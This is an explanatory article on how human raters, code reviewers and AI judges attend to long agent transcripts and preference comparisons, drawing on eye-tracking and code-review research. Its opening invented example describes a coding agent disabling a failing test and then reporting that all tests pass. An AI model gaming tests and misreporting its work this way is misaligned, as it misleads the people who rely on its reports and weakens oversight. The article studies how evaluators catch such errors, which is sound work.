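# What evaluators attend to when judging long agent transcripts

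## What does it mean for an evaluator to attend to part of an agent transcript?

An evaluator attends to part of an agent transcript by examining it and letting it affect the verdict. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its transcript, which some papers call a trace or trajectory, is the full record of one run. The evaluator is the person or, increasingly, the second language model that reads the transcript to judge whether the agent did its job. A transcript can be as long as a book, so human evaluators usually examine some parts and skip others, and they may judge a run successful despite errors in the parts they skipped. Attention in this sense is different from the "attention weights" inside a neural network.

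An invented run shows the parts of a transcript that an evaluator could examine. A shop owner tells an agent that the monthly sales report counts refunded orders as revenue, and asks it to fix this and make sure the tests pass. The agent writes a short plan. It then searches the shop's code for the word "refund" using a tool call, which is a command that software outside the model carries out. The tool output is a list of three files. The agent opens one of them, which adds 240 lines to the transcript, inserts a line that leaves out orders marked as refunded, and runs the tests. Near the bottom of 300 lines of test output, one line shows that a test failed because an order with a partial refund still counts in full. The agent writes in its reasoning that this test looks outdated. It edits the test file so that the test no longer runs, then reruns the tests and gets no failures, with "1 skipped"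 at the end of the output. In its final report, the agent tells the owner that refunded orders no longer count as revenue and that all tests pass.

That report is pleasant to read and about half true. The evidence against it is in other segments of the transcript: the first test output, the reasoning about the failure, and the edit to the test file. A segment is any part of a transcript that an evaluator can examine or skip separately. An owner who reads only the report will miss this evidence and accept the work.

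Real transcripts have the same parts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The outputs can take up most of the space. In a collection of failed runs by web-search agents, *SearchAuditor* (2026) reports an average of 65,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per run, of which 49,100 are tool output. Coding agents produce even longer records. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reports that the raw logs in its collection average 35,664 lines, and about four times that for one pairing of agent software and model.

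### Who judges a run, and what for

The shop owner judges a piece of work to decide whether to accept it. In a software company, a colleague often does this by reviewing a pull request, a set of code changes that someone proposes to merge into the main code.

Testers judge runs to learn what a model can do, but they mostly report pass rates, which leave out a good deal. The AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 runs of 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models, and found that one agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts. A pass rate doesn't distinguish those refusals from failures caused by a lack of skill. The institute's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that many of these transcripts are more than 10,000 words long. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains that the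 center's staff search transcripts for evidence of cheating, because agents sometimes cheat on tests.

Nobody can grade thousands of such runs by hand, so developers use AI judges, language models that read a transcript and predict whether the agent succeeded. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that passing a bad run is worse than failing a good one, because it inflates the reported success rate and certifies a broken agent, whereas failing a good run only wastes a retry.

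The third purpose is training. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more or less likely according to a score, called the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgments from raters, who typically compare two answers to the same request, and fit a reward model to those judgments. The standard reward model gives each answer a number r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point means a preference about 73% of the time. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Where a program can check the result,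 as when code must pass a test, developers can take the reward from that check instead. For the many agent tasks that allow no such check, *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) has an AI judge score each run against a fixed list of criteria and uses the weighted total as the reward. In each case, the reward applies to the whole run, including segments that nobody examined.

### Four stages between an error and a verdict

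For the agent to lose approval over the skipped test, the segment that reveals it must be available to the evaluator, who must then look at it, recognise that something is wrong, and let this change the verdict.

Some of the information about a run may be unavailable to evaluators before they start reading. *Graphectory Viewer* condenses its 35,664-line logs into diagrams of about 35 nodes, which makes loops and backtracking easy to see, but someone who works only from the diagram can't read the wording of a test failure. Even a complete transcript leaves out some information. Quinn and colleagues give their judge the agent's actions, the tool results, the user's replies and the final answer, but not the final database state, which determines whether the task succeeded.

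The stages multiply. Write the chance that an error changes the verdict as

P(available) × P(looked at, if available) × P(recognised, if looked at) × P(acted on, if recognised).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the test output is always available, half of all owners scroll to the failure, 60% of those understand it, and 80% of those reject the work. The error then changes 24% of verdicts. Teaching every owner to understand test failures would raise this to 40%, and getting every owner to scroll down would raise it to 48%. A count of missed errors alone does not show which remedy would change more verdicts. The detection rate is the probability that an evaluator notices a given kind of error in a given segment. When the segment is available, this is the probability of scrolling to the failure multiplied by the probability of then understanding it, which is 30% in this example.

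Radiologists have separated looking from noticing for decades. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody published a study that recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest x-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be cancer. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe the three types of miss that came from this work. In a search error, the eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, they stay or come back, but the clinician still does not report it. According to Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, a gaze within 2.8 degrees of a missed nodule counted as a recognition error if it lasted less than 600 milliseconds and as a decision error if it lasted longer. About 30% of the misses were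 search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so the clinician had looked at the nodule in about 70% of misses.

All three have counterparts in the shop owner's case. The owner may never scroll to the failure, may read "1 skipped" without registering it, or may question it and conclude that the agent had a good reason.

The radiology percentages should not be applied to agent transcripts. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, object that a single time limit may sort misses wrongly, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. When radiologists in one study described aloud what they were doing, the share of decision errors fell, but so did the number of misses, which suggests that talking changed the way they searched. The mix of errors also varies with the material. *What do we know about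 volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in lung screening with CT, where the reader scrolls through a stack of images, and almost no search errors in a virtual flight through the colon. Wu and Wolfe suspect that larger stacks, read under time pressure, shift the balance towards search errors. The same may be true of long transcripts, which resemble a CT stack more than a single x-ray, but this is a guess by analogy.

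### How researchers measure attention

Asking evaluators where they looked works badly. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. Researchers therefore record behaviour, but every kind of record misses at least one of the four stages.

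Eye-tracking comes closest to the second stage. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) explain its vocabulary in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, a study of code review. Researchers divide what is on the screen into areas of interest, such as one function of a program. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, and a saccade is the quick jump to the next. Total fixation time shows how long a reader spent on an area. Short saccades suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The minimum length of a fixation is a convention. Khojah and colleagues require more than 200 milliseconds, while Abid, Sharif and colleagues (2019), in *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods*, require more than 100. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) puts the popular guidelines anywhere from 100 to 300. The same glance at a log line may therefore count as reading in one study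 but not in another. Eye-trackers are also imprecise. The error in *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (2026) was 0.7 degrees, or 0.6 of a line of code, which is enough to record a look at the line that reports a failure as a look at the line next to it.

People also take in more than the point they fixate. One study of faint lung nodules put the useful radius of vision at 3.5 degrees. In another, which showed x-rays for 300 milliseconds, detection fell by half when the nodule lay 5 degrees from the point of fixation. Any figure for coverage, the share of the material that an evaluator examined, therefore depends on an assumption about how far from that point a reader can see. Wu and Wolfe put more trust in comparisons, such as a finding that people looked at more of an image under one condition than under another. They also warn against treating full coverage as the ideal. In one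 CT study, radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue, but that tissue contained 75% of the nodules. Looking at less of an image is one sign of expertise, so an experienced reviewer who skips most of a transcript may still read the parts that matter.

Mouse-tracking can record what a person reads without a camera. In *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, Wilcox, Ding and colleagues blur the page except for a small region around the pointer, so the pointer's path shows what the person read. The resulting reading times correlate well with eye-tracking data, and the method runs in an ordinary browser. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used it to build PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers with three raters for each pair, and found that raters tended to skip the ends of answers. They kept only pauses on a word that lasted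 between 160 and 4,000 milliseconds, and counted a section as read only if the rater spent at least a second in it. Several participants in a pilot complained that the blur slowed them down, and it also prevents the quick look over a whole page by which a person might spot a red error message in a log.

Logs of what was on the screen are even cheaper and suit long documents. They are strong evidence of what an evaluator didn't read, since an evaluator who never opened a tool output can't have read it, but weak evidence of what the evaluator noticed. Wu and Wolfe describe a study in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a stack of lung CT images. The images that contained it were on screen for nearly six seconds on average, and the radiologists looked directly at the gorilla for about a third of a second. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't notice it, although someone relying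 on a screen log would have concluded that all of them had seen it.

A review comment that correctly describes the skipped test proves that the reviewer both looked at it and understood it. The absence of a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer missed it, because reviewers also stay quiet about lines they have read and approved. Comments also depend on what reviewers choose to raise. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 15% of the changes resulting from code review concerned how the program functions, while the rest concerned matters such as structure and documentation. Time taken is the crudest measure because it doesn't show which parts the reviewer spent it on. In chest x-ray experiments that Adamo and colleagues review, radiologists spent about as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, but missed more of the abnormalities when there were two.

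Researchers can measure detection without tracking anyone's eyes by seeding errors, which means placing known errors in the material. The method is well developed in radiology, where researchers add a simulated nodule to a copy of an x-ray and compare how readers do on the two otherwise identical images. The clean copies matter because an evaluator who flags everything would catch every seeded error. For an AI judge, which has no gaze to record, a similar pair of transcripts shows whether an error affects the verdict. However, planted errors may be unlike the ones agents make, and planting many of them can change how people search, since the frequency of targets influences how well people find them. When an evaluator misses a seeded error, researchers also can't tell which stage failed unless they recorded gaze as well. Gaze studies, in turn, often don't measure detection. Khojah and colleagues,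 for example, planted faults in their code to make the task realistic but did not score whether reviewers found them, so their results cover only how reviewers looked at the code.

Showing people the same material twice helps distinguish random misses from consistent ones. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, had students look for a letter T among Ls and showed every display twice. People routinely miss 5 to 10% of targets in this task, though each T is in plain view. If misses are random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates, or 1% when both rates are 10%. If certain targets are unfindable, it should equal the smaller of the two rates, or 10% in the same example. The students' misses were almost entirely random, and a second look removes most misses of that kind. Li and colleagues point out that the result would differ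 if people habitually ignored one corner of the display. A transcript has many parts that readers habitually skip, such as 300 lines of test output, and a second reader with the same habits would skip them too.

### Short texts and long runs

Most gaze studies use texts far shorter than an agent's run. The files in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* average 77 lines, and reviewers had up to ten minutes. PreferRead's items average 356 words, including the request and both answers, and de Langis and colleagues excluded the longest tenth of the texts. The median run in *SearchAuditor* has 39,400 tokens, which is about 30,000 words by the usual rule of thumb, or more than eighty times the length of an average PreferRead item.

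Findings from short texts on a fixed screen can also fail to hold under more realistic conditions. In an earlier eye-tracking study, programmers read Java methods, which are self-contained blocks of code, of at most 22 lines on a fixed screen. The researchers concluded that programmers look most at the signature, the opening line that gives a method's name and inputs. Abid and colleagues repeated the task with 18 developers in a normal code editor, where they could scroll and see the rest of the program, and used methods of up to 80 lines. These developers looked most at the body of the method, and as methods grew longer, the five experts returned to the body more often relative to the signature. Length alone may not explain the reversal, because Abid and colleagues also changed the working environment, and method length did not seem to affect the 13 novices. Readers of an agent's transcript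 also have to scroll, and the average coding-agent log in *Graphectory Viewer* is more than four hundred times as long as an 80-line method.

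## Which parts of a model's answer do preference raters read?

Preference raters read the beginnings of answers more thoroughly than the ends, and they read less of the answers they go on to reject. The most direct evidence comes from PreferRead, a mouse-tracking dataset by de Langis and colleagues. The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific and paid each of them $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of answers. For each pair, participants used the mouse to read a blurred request and two blurred answers, then chose the more helpful answer and picked a reason from a list. The researchers told them to read both answers carefully.

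### What raters skipped and what they re-read

Raters rarely skipped the first words of an answer. The later a word came, the more often they skipped it, and the increase was sharper in rejected answers. De Langis and colleagues report that raters skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected answer and 15.6 in the chosen one. The paper doesn't define a skipped word, and these figures are hard to reconcile with its report that raters covered 55% of the words. The answers average about 136 words, so 55% coverage would mean raters skipped about 60 words in each. Reading 21.7 and 15.6 as percentages doesn't resolve the mismatch. The direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size, especially as the rejected answers were slightly shorter (130 words against 142) and so had fewer words to skip.

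People reading normally skip many words, particularly short and predictable ones, so coverage of 55% doesn't mean that raters ignored nearly half of each answer. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read chatbot answers of about 58 words, and found that the readers never fixated on 51% of the words. In PreferRead, the location of the skipped words is a better sign of unfinished reading than coverage is, since words like "the" are not concentrated at the ends of answers.

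Raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they chose in 38.4% of cases, to the request in 26.1% and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting, and suggest that raters would rather confirm that their choice is good than verify that the other answer is bad.

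Because three people judged each pair, the researchers could also compare raters who agreed with raters who didn't. Those who agreed re-read more often, while those who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and looped more often, going back and forth between the two answers. Coverage was nearly the same in both groups (58% and 57%), so de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily make judgments worse.

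Agreement between raters is a weak test of quality, though, because three raters who all stop two-thirds of the way through an answer will agree with one another and miss the same mistake in the last third. Agreement was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even when two raters agreed, only 16% of the words that either of them focused on were words that both focused on, so a second rater adds some coverage of individual words.

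The blur could have caused some of the skipping, since slower reading makes stopping more tempting. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used ordinary unblurred text. Their dataset, IFLLM, combines mouse positions with webcam-based gaze estimates for 1,336 exchanges between chatbots and 59 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. These workers also gave more attention to the early part of an answer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then went back over them. With long answers, they spent more of their time on the early part and advanced more slowly.

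Layout also affected where people looked. With two medium-length answers side by side, readers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer but on the upper middle of the left-hand one. Individuals varied a great deal too. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and turned back, and some barely read the answer. IFLLM probably underrepresents people who barely read, because Chang and colleagues removed 24 of their 83 workers after checks that included how much of the text each had viewed.

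### A long look can mean interest or trouble

In IFLLM, the further people read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. This matches PreferRead, where raters skipped less of the answer they chose. Seemingly in contrast, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that readers spent more time per word on rejected answers and fixated on the words more often, but the differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

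The two findings can both be true, because time per word and the share of an answer that someone reads are separate quantities. Someone may read a confusing answer slowly and then reject it. The set-ups also differed. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues showed one answer at a time, so readers could not abandon an answer because they saw a better one beside it. They also took the labels "chosen" and "rejected" from the dataset that supplied the answers, not from the people whose eyes they tracked, so some of those people may have preferred the "rejected" answer.

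He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, found no simple rule either. Their dataset, GREAT, records 38 students reading texts of about 65 words. The students fixated for less time in total on texts with higher quality scores, but they spent more viewing time per pixel and their eyes jumped backward more often. The researchers had predicted that higher-scoring texts would get less time per pixel, which they interpreted as faster reading. Together, the three gaze measures explained about 10% of the variation in the scores. The scores came from an existing set of human votes on chatbot answers rather than from the students, whose own ratings matched them 80% of the time.

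### Does gaze form a preference or follow it?

PreferRead's raters tended to finish on the answer they chose. This resembles the gaze cascade, which Shimojo and colleagues described in 2003 in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*. They showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. People looked equally at both faces at first, then gradually shifted their gaze towards the one they went on to choose.

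In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) found the same drift in a task that resembles preference rating. Thirty people made 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images, with the prompt on the same screen, and took 11 seconds per choice on average. They divided their gaze almost evenly between the images until about a second before they pressed a key to choose. When they pressed it, they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time. The location of the last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. A prediction from the other measures, such as total looking time and the number of return visits, was 68% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

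Before the final glance, people looked slightly longer at the image they went on to choose (2.30 seconds) than at the other (2.13 seconds). They switched between the images more often when they felt unsure (0.38 times a second) than when they were confident (0.31). Uncertainty may also explain the looping in PreferRead.

People might come to like what they look at, or they might look at what they have already picked. Shimojo and colleagues argued that each reinforces the other, and tested this by controlling where people looked. According to *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, making people shift their gaze to one face more often moved preferences towards that face by about 10%, while showing a face for longer without a gaze shift had no such effect. However, *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* notes that gaze also drifts towards the item people go on to pick when they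 are judging what they see rather than what they like, and even when they must pick the item they do not want. If looking increased liking, it would make them less likely to pick that item.

The attentional drift-diffusion model is a mathematical version of the causal view. It treats a choice as a running total of evidence that stops at one of two limits, one for each option. While someone looks at the left-hand item, the total moves towards "left" by an average of

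d × (r_left − θ × r_right)

at each step. Here r is the value the person places on an item, d sets the speed, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of whichever item the person isn't looking at. Suppose θ is 0.3 and both items are equally attractive. If each has a value of 2, looking left moves the total by 1.4d. If each has a value of 8, it moves the total by 5.6d. The last look should therefore matter more when both options are good.

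Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, checked this prediction against published experiments in which hungry people chose between snacks, and did not find the increase. They also tried a model in which gaze does not influence the choice, and a person decides first, then looks at the chosen snack before pressing the key. The model produced a gaze cascade but did not fully account for the extra time people spent looking at the item they chose. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze before a response probably reflects both the decision and what follows it.

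Looking at an option seems to have a small effect of its own on choice. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) had 217 people choose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. They used an eye-tracker to time when they prompted people to decide, so that the prompt usually came while the person was looking at a particular option. People valued a guaranteed 100 points the same as a 50% chance of 266 when the timing favoured the gamble, and the same as a 50% chance of 283 when it favoured the guaranteed option. In trials where gaze triggered the prompt, people had looked at both options for about the same total time, so the order of looking mattered more than the amount.

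The time a preference rater spends on the winning answer is poor evidence of scrutiny. A rater who returns to an answer just before choosing it may still be weighing it up or may have already decided. When raters skip the end of a rejected answer, they may be doing so because they have already rejected it. De Langis and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that raters often recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it.

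### Features that sway ratings without being read

Raters can see which of two answers is longer without reading either, and longer answers tend to win. The chosen answers in OASST-ETC were significantly longer than the rejected ones, and Chang and colleagues note that length is usually among the strongest signals in reward models that see only the text. A longer answer may contain more useful information, so this doesn't prove that raters reward length itself. But if raters don't read an answer's ending, any advantage they give it must come from its length or from a guess about its contents.

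These studies provide little evidence on formatting. Chang and colleagues randomly chose when to tell their chatbots to answer in bullet points, and knowing which answers had this instruction did not help them predict which ones people preferred. Formatting could still have an effect that they missed, because they had only 695 side-by-side comparisons and their prediction already used gaze and mouse data.

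Citations are a clearer example of something that can win votes without anyone checking it. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses users' votes on chatbots that search the web. Users tended to favour answers with more citations, almost as much when the sources were irrelevant to the claim as when they supported it. In a statistical model of the votes, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, where a positive coefficient means that answers with more of those citations tended to get more votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The irrelevant citations included sources that were only loosely related to the claim and sources whose connection to it the chatbot had made up. Users would generally have to open a source to discover that it was irrelevant, and Chang and colleagues point out that people seldom follow chatbots' links.

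*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which controls for answer length, found in two other datasets, however, that people preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. They also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, a fault that a rater can spot without leaving the page. Together, the two studies suggest that raters respond to the signs of good sourcing they can see in the answer, and much less to whether the source supports the claim.

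In *Learning Interpretable Descriptions of Preference Data*, Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for what influences raters' preferences without deciding in advance what those influences might be. Across seven datasets of human preferences, a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the signal that predicts which answer wins. These features are associated with favourable votes, but they don't show where raters looked, since raters may take in some features at a glance and have to read closely for others.

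Conversely, people can work on a text and not remember what it says. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 62 people to write an announcement or a post for a shared flat with a chatbot's help, then quizzed them on what their drafts said. Mei and colleagues used mouse and keyboard activity to predict which statements a writer would recognise. The predictions had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for recognised and unrecognised statements) of 81%, against 50% for guessing. Sustained activity, such as revising a statement or coming back to it, was especially informative. Rating a finished answer involves no revising, so a log of a rater's mouse activity would contain fewer of these clues.

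An experiment could test whether what raters read affects their verdicts by placing the same factual mistake near the start of an answer for some raters and near the end for others. If the flawed answer won more often when the mistake came late, and gaze records showed that raters had not reached it, then skipping text would be measurably worsening their verdicts. PreferRead, OASST-ETC, GREAT and IFLLM include no such test.

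### From two answers to one long run

PreferRead's items are far shorter than transcripts. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest texts, where readers would probably skip the most, so PreferRead may understate skipping even for chatbot answers. The texts in OASST-ETC and GREAT fit on a single screen. IFLLM comes closer to a transcript because its longer answers required scrolling, and its readers lingered near the top.

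Most raters reach the end of a chatbot's answer last, but an evaluator may well read the end of a transcript first, because it usually contains the agent's final report. This result therefore doesn't imply that evaluators skip the ends of transcripts. The tendency to stop reading once one has made up one's mind could still carry over. The shop owner from the earlier example, who is satisfied after reading that all tests pass, would then never open the test output, even though it comes earlier in the transcript. This is a guess, as PreferRead's raters had no final report to start from.

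Stopping early is also more reasonable in a comparison. If a rater is halfway through two answers, one is ahead by five points, and the unread halves could change the gap by at most four, reading on can't change the choice. If many of PreferRead's pairs were like this, that would help explain why coverage did not differ between raters who agreed and raters who didn't. The shop owner instead has to decide whether one piece of work is acceptable, and a single line about a failed test can be a reason to reject a run that looks excellent for hundreds of lines.

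The owner does have more reason to keep reading than PreferRead's participants, who received the same $3 whichever answers they chose, because the owner will use the sales report.

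## Where do code reviewers look in a change that spans several files?

Code reviewers tend to start at the top of the list of changed files, and they spend less time and leave fewer comments on files further down. The evidence that they also miss more errors in those files is weaker. It comes mainly from one experiment with two planted errors, and the file's position clearly mattered for one of them.

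Code review is the closest well-studied task to transcript reading. A pull request is a long piece of work divided into separate files, and a reviewer with limited time has to decide whether to accept all of it. Researchers can run experiments with errors seeded in the code, then check whether the patterns they find also appear in public records of hundreds of thousands of real reviews on sites such as GitHub.

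### Which lines draw the eye

*An Eye-Tracking Study of Java Programmers and Application to Source Code Summarization* (Rodeghero, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes the fixed-screen study that Abid and colleagues later repeated in a code editor. Ten professional programmers read short Java methods and wrote a summary of each, and the researchers compared the share of time the programmers spent on each part of a method with that part's share of the words. The programmers spent 18% of their time on the signature, which held 12% of the words, and 31% on control flow (the conditions and loops that determine which lines run), which held 37%. They spent about as much time on calls, where one method uses another, as the length of the calls would predict.

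When Abid and colleagues gave developers longer methods, the experts spent the most time on calls, which took 44% of their time and made up 38% of the code. Developers returned to control flow more often than to other code but did not spend significantly longer on it. Signatures took up a slightly smaller share of the time than of the code. The extra time on calls may reveal little about what the experts thought important, because calls often contain long names, and the difference was no longer significant for experts once Abid and colleagues adjusted for the number of characters.

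Both studies asked people to summarise code, and a signature is more useful for that than for finding a mistake. Abid and colleagues concluded from the novices' answers that the novices had written their summaries from the signature and avoided reading the code, especially in long methods. An evaluator who judges a run by the agent's final report takes a similar shortcut.

Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, in *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, recorded the gaze of five graduate students as each reviewed six programs of 12 to 23 lines. The students knew that every program contained one error. They usually skimmed the whole program before settling on particular parts, and had looked at 73% of the lines within the first 30% of the time. Those who hurried this first pass tended to take longer to find the error. Skimming everything first would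 be hard with an agent's log of 35,000 lines. Khojah and colleagues also tracked gaze during review, but to test whether people read code differently when it is labeled as written by an AI.

Looking at the faulty line is often not enough to find a bug. In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025) gave 21 programmers bug reports from three large programs, the biggest with 1.4 million lines, and up to half an hour to find the cause of each bug. Of the programmers' fixations, 75% were on 25% of the functions they looked at. Those who failed to locate a bug still looked at the faulty line but didn't recognise it, while those who succeeded went back to it or looked at it for longer. This extra attention may be as much a result of recognising the bug as a cause. Someone reviewing a new change has no description of the symptoms, as these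 programmers did, so would presumably recognise a faulty line even less often.

### Fewer comments further down the list

Most review tools list changed files alphabetically by folder and file name. This order is fairly arbitrary, so if files near the top get more comments, their position may be the reason.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) found that in pull requests with two to ten files, the number of review comments fell from the first files to the last. The study collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, but only 26,685 had any review comments, excluding those left by bots. The correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was weak, at −0.20, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect decline. It was −0.15 when the researchers looked only at the first submitted version of the code and the comments on it.

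Later files might get fewer comments for reasons other than position, such as containing smaller changes or being test files, which tend to come late in the alphabet and attract few comments anyway. Fregnan and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that took into account the lines added and deleted, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. Position still made a difference. By the model's coefficients, the last of five files has about 24% lower odds of getting any comment than an otherwise similar first file. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Being a test file cuts the odds by about half, so an edit like the one in the shop owner's example, where the agent hid its failure by changing a test file, would be less likely to draw a comment.

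Reviewers might also comment on a problem once, near the top, and ask the author to fix it everywhere else. Fregnan and colleagues read a random sample of 100 pull requests and found such comments in only eight.

The pattern also appears in commercial software. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of −0.12 in 9,475 reviews of changes to IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used code editor. The average review covered 14.8 changed files, of which 1.7 received comments. Listing the files with the largest changes first would have put the commented files slightly nearer the top.

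Reviewers do not always read files in the order they are listed. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) examined 23,241 pull requests with at least two comments and found that in 44.6% of them the first reviewer's comments did not follow alphabetical order. Some of these reviewers had started with the largest change, and others with the tests. But when they commented on many files, they stayed closer to alphabetical order, and Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that people fall back on the default order in large reviews. The order of comments is only a rough guide to reading order, because a reviewer can read everything before commenting. If many reviewers read files out of order, the weak correlations with list position may understate how much reading a file late reduces the attention it gets.

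### One experiment, two errors

Fregnan and colleagues also tested whether a file's position affects how well reviewers detect errors in it. They invited developers to review a made-up change online, with five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each, and did not mention that two of the files contained errors. They excluded people who did not finish and people who both left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes, which left 106 participants.

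One of the errors was a corner case in a function that calculates discounts. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other was a missing "break" statement in a list of shipping rates by country. Without it, the program applied the UK rate and then the default rate as well. The file with the corner case came first and the file with the missing break came last for 56 participants, and the two files were swapped for the other 50.

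| Planted error | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the corner case were 64% lower when its file came last. The odds were also lower for the missing break, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.346).

File position may still affect whether reviewers find the missing break. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts puts the odds of finding it in the first file at between 0.67 and 3.1 times the odds in the last. The ratio for the corner case, 2.75, lies inside that range, so the data are compatible with an effect of the same size on both errors.

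Fregnan and colleagues suggest that finding the two errors takes different kinds of effort. To find the corner case, a reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that they disagree. A missing break is a familiar pattern that a programmer can spot without understanding the rest of the function. Participants' remarks fit this account. One who missed the corner case admitted not reading the documentation carefully enough, and one who found the missing break had learned to check for it after making the same mistake. If reviewers stop making careful comparisons before they stop noticing familiar patterns, putting a file last in the list would make them more likely to miss a corner case in it than a missing break.

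This explanation is plausible but untested. There was only one error of each kind, so any other difference between the two could be responsible. Overall difficulty probably isn't the cause, since 52 people found the corner case and 50 found the missing break. It may also be due to chance that position seemed to affect the two errors differently, since a rough test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.25.

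Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last file for 6.09. The first file got more time whichever error it contained. But six minutes is a long time for a file of about 45 lines, so unless many participants barely opened the last file, most of those who missed the corner case there probably had the relevant lines on screen. They may have seen the faulty line without realising what was wrong with it, like the unsuccessful programmers in the study by Smith and colleagues.

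Afterwards, 73% of the participants disagreed that the file's position had influenced whether they found the corner case. They had no good way of knowing, since each saw the files in only one order and the effect is visible only by comparing the two groups.

### Do later files need more bug fixes?

If reviewers miss more errors in later files, developers should have to fix more bugs in those files afterwards. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for this pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages. Among files that developers later changed again, they counted a file as having had a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it fixed a bug in it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% of files in position 30.

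(Their paper also describes the 2022 experiment as finding that bugs in the first file were "64% more likely" to be detected. The original result was 64% lower odds in the last file, for one of the two errors.)

The trend is far too weak to help a reviewer decide which file to worry about. Files with a hidden bug had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for files without one, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. In an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 42% of reviewers reported following the default order, which would weaken any effect of position.

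The trend may also have little to do with how people review. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for how complex a file is or how often developers change it, both of which predict bugs. These factors can be related to alphabetical order because developers name folders after their contents. If folders late in the alphabet happen to hold more complex code, their files will have more bugs even if reviewers read every file equally closely. Rahman and colleagues also suspect that central, bug-prone code often comes early, which would bias the trend in the opposite direction. The experiment avoided this problem by putting the same file first for some reviewers and last for others.

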